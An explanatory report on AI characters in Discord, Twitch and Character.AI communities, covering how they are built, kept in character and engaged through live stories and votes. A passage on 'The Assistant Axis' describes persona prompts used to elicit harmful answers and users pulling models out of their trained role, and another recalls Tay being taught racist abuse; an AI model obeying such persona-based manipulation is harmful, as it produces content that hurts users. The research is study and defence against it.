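# AI characters in online communities: how members bond with them, are influenced by them and are put at risk

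## AI characters as members of a community

An AI character is a fictional figure with a name, a personality and a backstory, whose words a large language model generates. Millions of people talk to them in private, on apps like Replika and Character.AI. Other characters appear in a Discord server, on a Twitch stream or inside a game, where a whole community talks to them, watches them and in some cases decides what happens to them.

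In February 2023, a character named Catherine spent four days in the Discord server of DE, a shooting game still in development. In the game's story, she is a hacker pursued by a powerful company. Each day, members could read in the story channel what had happened to her and, after an introductory first day, vote on what she should do. *Fictional Worlds, Real Connections* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the format: "I'm chased by the evil agent, what should I do?" An average of 222 people a day voted by clicking an emoji, and the next instalment followed the majority. In a separate chat channel, anyone could write to Catherine throughout the day and get a reply in her voice. Writers had prepared the plot and its branches beforehand, while GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, generated her chat replies, except for some fixed answers to common questions.

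A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it writes a reply by making that prediction over and over. The same model can produce a tax adviser or a pirate. Developers make it produce Catherine with a persona, a written description of a character's traits, history, goals and manner of speech that they put before the conversation. *Personas Evolved* (2025) reports that a user can make a character on Character.AI by filling in four boxes (name, description, tagline and greeting), and notes that researchers often use "persona", "agent" and "character" interchangeably. Here, the persona is the text, which members usually never see, and the character is the figure they build up from what they read.

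Discord divides each community, called a server, into channels for messages on different subjects. An administrator can add a bot, a program that has its own account, reads what people post and replies under its own name. In *Botender* (2025), a research system that lets members design such a bot together, a language model checks whether each new message calls for a response. On Twitch, by contrast, a channel belongs to one streamer, who broadcasts live video, often of a game, while viewers type in a chatroom beside the video and the streamer answers aloud. Seering, Luria and colleagues note in *It Takes a Village* (2020) that most channels are active only during the broadcast, so people in the chatroom are reacting to the same thing at the same moment.

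### One character, many listeners

In a companion app, each user talks to the character privately. In a community, many people talk to one character, everyone can read its replies, and members discuss them with each other. One DE player mentioned that Catherine had given someone else a different answer, and another recalled that she had "scolded" somebody in the Chinese-language channel. Sun and colleagues point out that players could not compare experiences like this in a one-on-one app like Replika. A member can get to know a community character partly by watching how it treats other people.

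When a character talks in front of a community, somebody may also notice when it goes wrong. *AI Assistants to Enhance and Exploit the PETSc Knowledge Base* (2025) describes a Discord bot for users of a scientific software library. Developers can vet the bot's answers to emailed questions in a back channel. Anyone can also message the bot directly and keep the exchange private, and the paper warns that these users may then see false statements that nobody has checked. The bot has no fictional persona, but the same contrast between vetted and private replies applies to AI characters.

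It is harder to build an AI character for group conversation than for one-on-one conversation. Sapkota and Shah (2025), in *Multi-Party Conversational Agents*, explain that a system with several conversation partners has to interpret the social dynamics among them as well as the meaning of their words. It has to work out who is talking to whom, and whether a remark invites it to reply or is part of an exchange between two friends. These questions rarely arise with one user.

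### Terms for the bond

The sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl wrote in 1956 of the "para-social" ties that television viewers formed with people on the screen. Researchers have since distinguished parasocial interaction, the feeling of contact during a single encounter, from a parasocial relationship, a largely one-sided bond that outlasts the encounter. In an example from AURA Lab's online explainer *parasocial interaction*, a viewer who speaks back to a news anchor during the broadcast is having a parasocial interaction, while a viewer who misses the anchor during her holidays has a parasocial relationship. Schramm, Liebers and colleagues (2024), in *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters*, reviewed 281 studies and found that 86 used a questionnaire that does not separate interactions from relationships well enough.

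Unlike a television anchor, an AI character can answer the viewer, so the word "parasocial" may not fit the bond between them. The Cambridge Dictionary's definition includes a felt connection with an artificial intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge's *Why people form parasocial relationships* (2025), but researchers are less sure that the word applies. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* distinguishes chatbots from celebrities and fictional figures because chatbots respond. Kowert and Daniel, in *The one-and-a-half sided parasocial relationship*, had already found the term too narrow for human streamers on Twitch, who can reply to a viewer, and called the bond "one-and-a-half" sided. Lopez and Taylor (2026) give the most useful answer in *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* by separating the software from the figure it plays. A fan who chats with a film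 hero on Character.AI has a real exchange with a chatbot and a parasocial one with the hero, who takes no part in it.

Attachment is a stronger claim. In psychology it means a bond in which a person stays close to someone, turns to them for comfort in distress, gains confidence to explore from them, and suffers when they are gone. The standard example is an infant's bond with its mother. *Human-AI attachment* (Shu, Lai and He, 2026) cites research in which users of the companion app Replika grieved when they could not reach it, which comes close to this meaning. It also cites studies that use the word much more loosely. Some borrow from consumer research and define attachment as the degree to which a product supports a person's self-image. People who would not be upset if the service closed may well score high on that measure.

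Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. Very simple cues can trigger it. In a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, which Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, people watched triangles and circles move about a screen and described a scene of pursuit, conflict and fear. Fluent language is a much richer cue than moving shapes, and designers can add names, avatars, emojis and "typing" indicators. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) lists all four of these additions among the features that may prompt anthropomorphism.

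A character is believable to the extent that it seems to have its own emotions, personality and motives within its fictional world. Catherine became more believable when she turned down a player's request for a date, because the refusal fitted a wary hacker with other things on her mind. Believability doesn't require thinking the character is real, just as readers can find Hamlet believable without thinking he exists. The research literature is somewhat unclear on this point. Sun and colleagues quote a definition in which users come to believe that they are observing a sentient being, but their own study used the much weaker criteria of emotions, personality and motivation.

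### Bots in communities before language models

Histories of AI characters usually start with ELIZA, a program from the mid-1960s that used simple rules to turn users' statements back into questions. People still credited it with intelligence and personality. ELIZA and, for decades, most of its successors talked to one person at a time, but the text-based virtual worlds of the early internet had resident bots. One of them, Julia, answered newcomers' questions in the early 1990s, and *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her* recounts that its author began using these worlds partly to meet her.

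Around 2000, researchers placed a program called Cobot in LambdaMOO, a virtual world with hundreds of regular users. Cobot collected statistics on who did what to whom and reported them on request. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues report in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that this made it one of the objects and people that users there interacted with most. The team then let users train it. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments over five months, and that the program used these to adjust its unprompted behaviour.

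The idea of AI characters as members of a community got a bad reputation in 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter. Users taught it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

Seering, Luria and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Dyadic Interactions*, searched for bots that took part in groups and found few. Of 104 research papers on chatbots, 91 dealt with one-on-one conversation, six with bots that broadcast messages to many people, and six with bots that conversed with several users. A search outside academia turned up 130 chatbots, of which 103 were one-on-one and 13 took part in group conversation, though the researchers warn that this list may not be representative. Every bot in the research papers was meant as a tool for a community rather than a member of it. Community members sometimes treated a bot as more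 than the tool its developer had planned. Several Twitch channels grew fond of TranscriberBot, an accessibility aid, partly because it failed to transcribe their jargon.

The same team brainstormed several hundred ideas for bots with a place in a group and sorted them into seven roles: antagonist, archivist, authority figure, dependent, clown, social organiser and storyteller. Their example of a storyteller was a pair of bots in two channels with a secret romance, whose plot would advance only if members got involved. Catherine is recognisably a similar kind of character. *GroupGPT* (2026) still describes research on group chatbots as limited, even though OpenAI has added group chats to ChatGPT and Tencent has put group assistants into its Yuanbao app. Those products are assistants, and users don't vote on what happens to them.

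### BabyBot

Seering and colleagues went on to build a chatbot in the dependent role, called BabyBot. They put it into the Twitch channel of a streamer with about 1,500 followers and 10 to 30 viewers at a time, where it ran for ten broadcasts over three weeks in the summer of 2019. It contained no language model. Fixed rules governed most of its early behaviour. For instance, it would go into a "hungry" state, and viewers could type "!feed" and name a food. It generated sentences with a Markov chain, which records which words followed each word in earlier text and picks each next word according to how often it followed the last one. All of that text came from the channel's own chat, so the bot's vocabulary consisted of words its members had written.

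The researchers also programmed the bot to grow up on a timer, passing through baby, toddler, adolescent and teenage phases. It began with gurgles, then used single words, then longer and longer sentences. To avoid another Tay, they chose a friendly community, kept messages with banned words out of the bot's vocabulary, and had a researcher watch every broadcast, ready to shut the bot off, though this was never needed.

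At first members tested BabyBot. They asked it odd questions, swore at it and, in one case, typed that they were pouring scalding water over it. The abuse was mostly playful and it faded. Members competed to be the last to hold the baby. They tried to work out its tastes in food and never discovered that the program simply picked words with more syllables. One member kept feeding it vodka, and when the bot later produced the phrase "some vodka thinking", the response was "I'm so proud". Others tried to undo the damage, telling the bot off for a remark about hitting and chastising a member who had lied to it. Halfway through, the community decided that BabyBot had outgrown its name, held a poll and renamed it PeteBot. Soon afterwards a regular bought it a five-dollar subscription to the channel, the usual mark of a loyal member, and people began to greet it when they arrived.

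Members interacted with the bot less than the anecdotes suggest. Of the 46 people who posted in the channel during the study, 18 ever addressed the bot. Their 550 messages to it made up about a tenth of everything members wrote. The bot posted 1,154 times, slightly more than half of them unprompted.

Seering and colleagues concluded that Tay failed more because of a flawed premise than because of poor technology, and that a bot that learns from its users can behave acceptably if a community with settled norms "raises" it. One well-behaved channel under constant supervision is not enough to establish this. The researchers also judged that members had come to treat BabyBot as an agent with a personality, far more so than Nightbot, a utility bot in the same channel with similar technical foundations. They did not claim that members treated BabyBot as one of themselves, and they acknowledged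 that three weeks of interest might be due to novelty. Because they worked from chat logs and video and did not ask members about their feelings, the study shows that people acted like parents, as much to amuse each other as for any other reason, but not whether anyone was attached to the bot.

Members enjoyed BabyBot most when its sentences almost made sense and they could argue over the meaning. They found it less engaging when it passed for another user. This finding may not carry over to newer characters, because language models seldom produce such near-nonsense.

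In a companion paper, *Designing Chatbots as Community-Owned Agents*, Luria, Seering and colleagues (2020) asked who the bot belonged to. They defined a community-owned agent as one that members regard as jointly theirs, and traced this sense of ownership to three features of the design. Members had helped to create the bot by shaping its vocabulary and name and filling the gaps in its thin backstory. They also felt responsible for how it turned out. Finally, the bot sometimes singled out individual members. For example, it delighted a woman whom others teased as the channel's "mother" by declaring that she was "nobodys mom of any kind".

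Members felt that they owned the bot but did not actually own it. When they voted for the name PeteBot, the researchers opened the new Twitch account and switched the login. Luria and colleagues acknowledge that commercial bots pose a problem because their providers control the agent and collect the data, and they warn against designing for a "false sense of ownership". That warning applies even more to a character that a company can rewrite overnight.

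### Where the evidence comes from

Research on AI characters comes from three settings, and a finding from one may not hold in another. Story characters in player communities, such as Catherine and her predecessor David, are closest to a public, steerable character, but the studies of them are few and small. Only 15 members filled in the questionnaires about Catherine.

AI streamers perform for a live audience. The best known is Neuro-sama, an AI VTuber (a livestreamer with an animated avatar and AI-generated speech instead of a human performer). *Unveiling the role of virtual streamer's interaction attributes*, a related paper, proposes that consumers form stronger parasocial relationships with virtual streamers whose interaction seems more human.

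Characters on companion platforms have by far the most users. Character.AI alone has more than 20 million a month, and most of the evidence on emotional dependence and other harms comes from private apps of this type. Users of these apps can't see each other's conversations with characters, but they form communities elsewhere. Lopez and Taylor studied 813 comments from Reddit, a public discussion site where fans compare their reasons for talking to characters.

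## How a fixed persona is built and kept consistent

Catherine's replies depended on more than her persona. Sun and colleagues report that when a player wrote to her, a program checked the message for offensive words, looked for an answer the writers had prepared, and called GPT-3 only if it found none.

### From a player's message to Catherine's reply

The word filter checks both the player's message and the character's reply for listed terms. Because it only matches words, it misses insults phrased in everyday language.

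The message then goes to the Clue Finder, a program the team added for Catherine after running David's story. It has a list of topics, such as Domain, the company that pursues her. Each topic comes with a prepared text and sometimes a picture. Players rarely type the exact words on the list, so the Clue Finder uses a model called SentenceTransformer to turn each sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they share few words.

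The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the first number in one list times the first number in the other, plus the second times the second, and so on through the lists. The bottom is the length of one list times the length of the other, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

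In an invented example with three numbers per sentence (a real embedding has hundreds), the entry on Domain has the embedding (3, 4, 0) and a player's question, "Who runs Domain?", has (4, 3, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 + 12 + 0 = 24. Both embeddings have length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. "Do you like pizza?", at (0, 3, 4), has a similarity of 12/25 = 0.48 to the same entry. With a cut-off of 0.8, the first question gets the prepared text about Domain and the second gets a reply from GPT-3. Sun and colleagues do not give their real cut-off. A prepared answer arrives faster and saves the cost of a call to OpenAI.

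GPT-3 keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to send it everything it needs each time. Catherine's prompt had three parts: a description of the character, the current state of the story, and the last five rounds of chat. A short prompt of this kind, again invented, might read:

> I am Catherine, a hacker who works in a clinic in Skuld City in 2045. I am brave and determined, and I don't trust strangers. Domain once controlled my mind, and I want revenge. David is like a big brother to me.
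>
> Today Domain's agents followed me home. I am hiding on a roof and have to choose between running and fighting.
>
> A player asked if I was hurt, and I said I had survived worse. Now the player wants to know whether David can help. I answer:

In the real system, the last part was the chat record, not a summary. GPT-3 continues the text, and the program posts the continuation as Catherine's reply. The first paragraph establishes her voice and loyalties, the second explains why she might be short of breath, and the third provides the context for what the player is talking about. The team shortened the character description to make room for the story part, which grew with every instalment.

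### How an invented boss became canon

A prompt can't cover everything that players might ask. David, the hero of the first story, had run away from a pharmaceutical institute called BioTech. During his event in November 2022, players asked him who ran the institute, and GPT-3 made up a name, Gustav Weiz. More players then asked about Weiz, and GPT-3 supplied more details. It invented other names too, but this one came up most often because players kept using it, and each question about Weiz put his name back into the recent chat, where the model could reuse it.

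The writers liked Weiz, so they added him to David's prompt as the head of BioTech, which made him canon, an established part of the character's world. They also rewrote the ending. Originally, another faction inside BioTech was controlling the story's villain. In the new version, Weiz has his subordinates restrain the villain and warns David to keep the company's secrets. The writers left out invented details that added little to the plot. Sun and colleagues point out that the name resembles that of Gustavo Fring, the businessman and crime boss in the television series *Breaking Bad*, so GPT-3 may have been reproducing something from its training data.

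Weiz was a lucky accident that depended on writers who were watching the channel and free to change the plot. David also made up a password, and a false clue like that can send players looking for something that doesn't exist.

The team therefore fixed Catherine's answers to basic questions, such as her age and the cities and gangs of her world. This left GPT-3 less room to invent things on these points. But of the eight members interviewed, one complained of illogical replies, another complained of contradictions, and a third wanted generated answers even if Catherine might go off topic. The Clue Finder's design probably explains some of this. It returned the same text whatever had happened in the story or the conversation, and a slightly rephrased question could fall below the cut-off and get a different answer from GPT-3.

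Sun and colleagues describe the underlying problem as balancing openness with consistency. A character that can talk about anything will eventually contradict its canon, while one that sticks to a script repeats itself and ignores what people say to it. The researchers recommend fewer fixed replies and better ways of managing what the model generates.

Members' ratings are weak evidence on this point. Members scored Catherine slightly lower for consistency than Jerry, an older GPT-3 chatbot on the same server. *Talk with Hybrid Agents* (Sun, 2024) prints the full questionnaire, in which a single item covered both whether the character's replies were logical and whether later remarks matched earlier ones, so a low score could mean either problem. Jerry also had no plot, and so had far fewer facts to get wrong.

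The Weiz episode suggests a compromise in which the model may improvise but only the writers can add to the canon. The canon must then be stored separately from the character's memory of its chats. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction between what a character can recall and what the game has recorded. A remembered remark may describe a plan that nobody carried out or a mistaken belief. If the program treats the remark as fact, the character will be wrong even if it remembers the chat perfectly.

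A fact can also be true in the story without the character having any way to know it. *Staying In Character* (2026) proposes a memory that checks whether the character has access to a fact before using it. Catherine's writers had a simpler protection because her story prompt grew only as the plot advanced.

### Remembering who said what

Five rounds of chat is very little. If a player tells Catherine about a bad day at work and comes back in the evening, she will respond as if they had never met, unless the prompt happens to contain the earlier exchange.

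The problem is worse in a busy channel. Catherine's channel carried 20,767 messages in four days, an average of three to four a minute. If the program kept the last five rounds across the whole channel, a remark would have dropped out of the prompt after about three minutes, and the prompt would have mixed several people's conversations. If it kept five rounds for each player, those conversations would have stayed separate, but the prompt would have left out what Catherine had just said publicly to other players. Sun and colleagues do not say which method they used.

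*GroupMemBench* (2026), a test of memory in group chats, notes that almost all memory systems for AI agents assume a single user. In a group, a longer memory is not enough, because the program also has to track who holds which belief and adapt its reply to the person it is addressing. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) cites this test and two others in which general-purpose memory systems did substantially worse in group or long-running conversations. In some set-ups, a plain text search did about as well as those systems. The system proposed in *SpeakerMem-R1* keeps the original messages and adds separate notes on each person and on the group, so that it can trace a claim back to whoever made it.

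Knowing who is speaking greatly improves personalisation. *AFA* (2026) describes an assistant for shared homes that identifies the speaker and then retrieves that person's memories. This raised its score on the researchers' own personalisation measure from 35.7% to 61.3%. Identifying the speaker is easier for a Discord bot than for a device in a living room, because every message comes with an account name.

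The account name also lets a character recognise a player in two places. In *LLM-Driven NPCs*, Song (2025) built a non-player character (a game figure that no human controls) and connected it to both a game and a Discord bot. Whenever the player writes, the program saves the message to an online database with the user's identity, the time and the platform. It then retrieves the last six rounds of conversation, adds the character's background and rules, and sends the result to the language model DeepSeek-R1. It saves the reply in the same database, so the character can refer to it later on either platform.

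In Song's test, a player gave his name in the game and said he would ask his father what it meant. When he moved to Discord, the character greeted him by name and asked whether he had spoken to his father. In another Discord exchange, a player asked to see the character, and it invited him into the game. The program keeps a "favourability" score, and the character's tone becomes warmer as the score rises. Only conversations in the game can raise the score, to reflect the difference between meeting somebody and chatting online.

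These exchanges show that the connection works, but Song did not study how players responded to it. The prototype also inherits the short memory of Sun and colleagues' system. Song expects the character to forget a player's name after about twenty rounds unless the program sends the whole history, which makes each prompt longer and more expensive.

As a remedy, Song proposes searching the history and retrieving only what is relevant. *Fixed-Persona SLMs with Modular Memory* (2025) describes a system that does this for game characters on ordinary home computers. It stores past conversations separately from facts about the world and uses cosine similarity to find the entries closest to the player's message. Several innkeepers in a game can share one language model and still remember different guests. Retrieval can still fail. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, characters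 in simulated towns missed relevant memories and embellished others, even when people judged their behaviour believable.

### Drifting out of character

A character can stop sounding like itself even when its facts are right. Researchers call this persona drift, in which a model's behaviour gradually moves away from its assigned role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds. The suspected cause is that the persona makes up a shrinking share of the text the model works from, so the conversation influences the model more than the persona does.

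*Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models lost their personas over long dialogues but kept them better in role-play conversations. This is encouraging for a character like Catherine, whose players mostly want to discuss her predicament. Models with a persona were also worse at following instructions than models without one, and the gap closed only as the persona faded and the models returned to their default behaviour.

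Developers can remind the model of its role. The system in *AI YOU Town* (2026) stores notes on a character's identity, style of speech, values and recent promises, and rewrites them every ten turns. Developers can also train the model on examples of the character. *Point of Order* (2025) measured how recognisable each speaker was early and late in simulated public meetings. Recognisability changed by an average of 0.128 for models that had only a prompt and 0.080 for models with extra training, though training helped in only 12 of 18 matched comparisons.

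A software fault can also make a persona disappear suddenly. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated Paul, a personal assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user over Discord. One day in February 2026, the assistant answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as someone else and denying that it could send messages on Discord. Fraile Navarro first blamed the automated status checks that had filled the conversation, but the failure never occurred in 46 tests with the persona in place, including a replay of the original conversation.

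The real cause was that the software sent the persona only at the start of a session. On later turns the model received the conversation but not the instructions that made it Paul. Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault in 40 sessions and saw at least one sign of failure in 37 of them, but saw none in 20 sessions that included the persona on every turn. Putting the persona back restored Paul in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it. Sun and colleagues' system avoided this fault because it put the character description into every prompt.

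The loss of the persona was not always obvious. When a conversation with a real person came just before the fault, the model carried on as Paul in all 20 tests. In other sessions it failed and then seemed to recover, but when Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these agents who was speaking, only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the persona. A community could therefore keep chatting with a character that has lost its identity and not notice until someone asks who is speaking.

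Paul reverted to Claude, the model's default identity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that default inside three other language models. They built on earlier research into persona vectors, which found that character traits correspond to directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that companies train their models to be. The researchers named the direction from the average role to the default assistant the Assistant Axis.

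They then tracked the models' position on this axis through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the users. The models stayed close to the assistant role in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it when a user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted well where the model's next reply would fall on the axis, which suggests that users can pull a model out of its role quite quickly.

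Lu and colleagues could also hold a model in place, with a method they call activation capping. At selected layers of the network, the program replaces the activations h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations h extend along it, and τ is the minimum allowed value. The formula raises ⟨h, v⟩ to τ when it falls below that minimum and otherwise changes nothing. In tests with prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping cut such answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of general ability.

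This method is a poor fit for fictional characters because it stabilises the assistant, whereas a game studio wants its pirate or ghost to stay far from it. Lu and colleagues did find that models further from the assistant gave harmful answers more often, but the role also mattered. A demon behaved worse than an angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant. A studio would need a similar technique that holds the model at the character's own position, which Lu and colleagues did not test.

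### Sounding like a strategist and playing like one

A model may keep talking like a character without making the choices that character would make. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) tested this in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, using a board game of world conquest similar to Risk. They gave four language models 50 varied personas, including a geopolitical strategist and a struggling high-school student. Before play began, the model set priorities such as attacking the strongest player or reinforcing a border. A program then picked moves at random, favouring those that fitted the priorities.

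In one version, the model read the persona and set the priorities directly. With GPT-4, how strategic a persona sounded barely correlated with how well it played (0.08 and 0.05 in two runs, where 1 is a perfect match). In the other version, the model first answered a personality questionnaire in character, and a fixed formula turned its answers into priorities. The correlations rose to 0.49 and 0.40. In one of these runs, the strategist persona came first and the persona of a young child laughing at a street performer came last.

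With the questionnaire, players' rankings were less stable from one run to the next than when the model set the priorities directly, and the benefit was weaker with one of the smaller models. The models also couldn't change their priorities during a game. Still, developers have a reason to test what a character does as well as how it talks. Unlike a game character that acts on its own, Catherine had writers who planned her options and a community that chose between them, so her team largely avoided the problem.

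### Who writes the personas

A small team created Catherine and David, consulting the game's developers and keeping to its official story. On Character.AI, users write the characters, mostly for private conversations. Two large studies have examined these characters.

In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) analysed 2,135,118 English-language greetings collected between July 2024 and January 2025. A greeting is the character's opening message, which both the user and the model see. Character.AI also lets creators write a detailed persona in a "definition" of up to 32,000 characters of text, but only 4% of the bots in the sample had one. A third had a long description (up to 500 characters). Most creators therefore leave a lot for the model to fill in.

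Building a consistent persona is easier when the model already knows the figure from elsewhere. By Lee and Joseph's strict count, 25.5% of the characters came from an existing fandom, meaning a fictional world or a real celebrity with a following. The share was 53.8% by a looser count that accepted any name linked to a fandom. Animated series and video games attracted the most conversations. Many of the other characters followed familiar plots, such as school crushes, arranged marriages and boyfriends who would rather play video games. Some offered therapy, and others let users play out experiences such as coming out as transgender.

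A greeting often gives the user a role too. Two raters who did not know the study's purpose compared the user with the other characters in a sample of greetings. They rated the user as less powerful in 42.8% of their answers and more powerful in 16.8%, and as more feminine in 33.3% and less feminine in 9.7%.

In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) examined these relationships more closely. They collected 5,761,412 characters and analysed the text creators wrote for 2,468 of them, all in English. Of these, 1,468 were among the most popular and 1,000 were chosen at random.

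| What the creator wrote into the character | Most popular | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Clearly non-intimate relationship | 5% | 6% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Jealous or obsessive devotion | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Figure from an existing fandom | 39% | 57% |
| School setting | 20% | 14% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |

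The "intimate" category includes spouses, secret crushes and characters whose flirtatious manner suggests that romance may follow. Among popular characters whose gender the creator specified, 87% of descriptions included at least one man. Typical pairings give the character power over the user, as a boss, a celebrity or a school bully. Violence, obsession and unequal power were more common among popular characters than in the random sample, so these themes seem to attract users as well as creators.

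Both studies show what creators asked for, but not how the characters then behaved. Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 posts on Reddit, where users complained of characters that forgot things or proposed marriage after a single compliment. Users blamed the creators, the company, or other users they thought had taught the characters bad habits. Creators had trouble working out how their text affected the replies, and some warned in the greeting that they could not fully control what the character would say.

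## How a live story and daily votes draw players in

Catherine's writers released her plot as a live story, a series of daily instalments in which the character reports her situation and asks the community what to do.

### A day in the story

A program posted one instalment a day in the story channel, under the character's name. It read like a page from a short novel and came with illustrations the team had made beforehand with the image generator Midjourney. Once the story was under way, each instalment ended with a decision. In one of David's instalments, Catherine has just shot him, and he must decide whether to keep trusting her.

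Members voted by clicking an emoji beneath the instalment, and anyone could see which option was ahead. A visible running total makes it easy to vote with the majority, though Sun and colleagues do not discuss whether early votes influenced later ones.

While the vote was open, members talked to the character, Catherine, in the chat channel. They could ask about her predicament, argue for an option or give her advice. Her replies reflected the latest instalment. The next day, the program published the instalment that followed from the winning option, and a new vote began.

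Both events began with a warm-up, in which members got to know the character but had nothing to decide, followed by three days with choices to vote on. David's warm-up lasted three days and Catherine's lasted one. Hers included hints about David's story for people who had missed his event. The team hoped that members would treat Catherine more thoughtfully once they knew her.

### How much the vote decides

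Since the writers had prepared every branch, members could choose among their options but could not add one of their own.

Even a few votes can create a lot of work for the writers. Suppose each of three votes has two options and the branches never rejoin. The story then has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible endings, and the writers need 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 instalments after the first, though members will read only three of them. Writers of branching games usually avoid this by rejoining the branches, which makes each choice matter less.

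A single member had very little power over the result. With two options, one vote decides the result only if everyone else is evenly split. If 222 other people (Catherine's daily average) chose at random, the chance of a tie would be about 5%. If each of them had a 60% chance of choosing the more popular option, the chance of a tie would be about 1 in 1,700.

Members could also affect the plot by talking. Their questions about the head of BioTech led the writers to change David's ending.

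Some players doubted that they had made any difference, although the team had told members that Catherine needed their votes and conversation to make her choices. Of the eight players interviewed afterwards, two felt that they had little personal impact on her story, and three were unsure how their input affected her (one player said both). Two compared the experience to following the set routes of a dating simulation game.

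A concert experiment suggests one reason for these doubts. In *CrowdForge*, Hopkins, Ma and colleagues (2026) let 19 audience members vote by phone before each seven-minute set. Depending on the set, people voted on the music (partly AI-generated), the virtual performers and scenery projected behind the musicians, or both. The researchers concluded that people's sense of control depended mainly on whether they could observe the effects of their choices. When people could vote on everything, nobody skipped the vote on tempo, but 30.8% to 38.5% skipped the votes on effects for individual AI instruments, which are harder to hear. The evidence is thin, since only 14 people completed the questionnaire and their ratings on its main scale of control did not differ significantly between the three kinds of vote.

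Catherine's players saw which option won and read what happened next. They never read the instalment the losing option would have produced, so they could not know whether their vote had changed the course of the story or only the next scene.

Other formats give an audience more direct control. *VIBES* (2025) discusses Twitch Plays Pokémon, in which viewers jointly operated the buttons of a livestreamed game and did not have to wait for a writer to offer them a choice. A community later grew up around it, with a story of its own.

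Members can suggest anything they like in the chat to a character that runs on a language model, but this extra freedom may not give them more influence over the story. *Elsewise* (2026), which presents a tool for writing interactive stories with AI, explains that being able to take an action gives people meaningful influence only if the underlying system can carry it through. Participants who wrote stories with the tool rated their players' influence as only moderate. A member could urge Catherine to flee to another city, and GPT-3 might well have her agree, but she would stay in Skuld City unless the writers had prepared that branch.

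### The two events in numbers

DE's Discord server had 97,841 members, but only 7,006 had ever sent more than five messages, and between 100 and 200 were active. DE runs on blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. Sun and colleagues explain that many people join blockchain games' servers after seeing a promotion, then wait to see how the project develops.

| | David | Catherine |
|---|---|---|
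| Date | November 2022 | February 2023 |
| Length | 6 days | 4 days |
| Days with a choice | 3 | 3 |
| Messages in the character's channel | 31,278 | 20,767 |
| Messages per day | 5,213 | 5,192 |
| People who wrote to the character | 1,049 | 907 |
| People who wrote more than ten times | 287 (27%) | 317 (35%) |
| Average voters per day | 206 | 222 |
| Share of all messages on the server | 30.18% | 89% |

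Both characters attracted several times as many people as the server's usual active membership, though only about 1% of everyone who had joined. Catherine had fewer visitors than David, but more of them became regulars, even though her event was two days shorter. If the message counts include the characters' own replies, members wrote considerably fewer messages than the totals.

Catherine's channel had 10,511 fewer messages than David's, and nearly all of the difference is explained by the length of the events, since hers lasted four days and his lasted six. At David's average of 5,213 messages a day, a four-day event would have produced 20,852 messages, only 85 more than Catherine's. Sun and colleagues attribute her lower total to a quieter server, because David's event had coincided with a test of the game that brought in more players.

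Activity around David dropped as his event went on, so the team made Catherine's shorter. Given this decline, which the daily averages don't show, his first four days were probably busier than hers. Neither event shows whether a live story could hold a community's interest for a month.

Catherine's and David's channels were equally busy, but hers made up 89% of the server's activity and his only 30%, because the other channels were much quieter during her event. Dividing each channel's messages by its share gives the total for the whole server. Subtracting the channel's own messages then leaves about 640 messages a day in other channels during Catherine's event and about 12,060 during David's. Sun and colleagues describe Catherine as a catalyst for engagement, but her larger share doesn't show that she drew more activity than David.

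Catherine attracted as many messages on a nearly silent server as David had during a busy game test, so a character does not seem to need a lively server to find an audience. She may also have drawn people away from other channels. Sun and colleagues do not report how much members wrote in the ordinary weeks before and after her event, which is needed to tell whether she did.

### Catherine and Jerry

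The team compared Catherine with the server's older chatbot, Jerry, to find out what the story added. Jerry had been there since about April 2022. He was supposedly "a traveller in the metaverse", but his story never developed and members didn't vote on what he did.

Fifteen of the most active core members took part in the comparison. Twelve were men, and most were under 35. All had taken part in both David's and Catherine's events. Before Catherine's event, they chatted with Jerry and filled in a questionnaire about him. After it, they answered the same questions about her, plus extra ones about the story.

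Catherine scored higher than Jerry on all three measures of believability (emotions, personality and motivation). Her biggest leads were on emotion and engagement. Jerry scored slightly higher on consistency, satisfaction, usefulness and enjoyment. Members found Catherine easier to talk to and learned to do so more quickly. Sun and colleagues suggest this was because they had already practised on Jerry.

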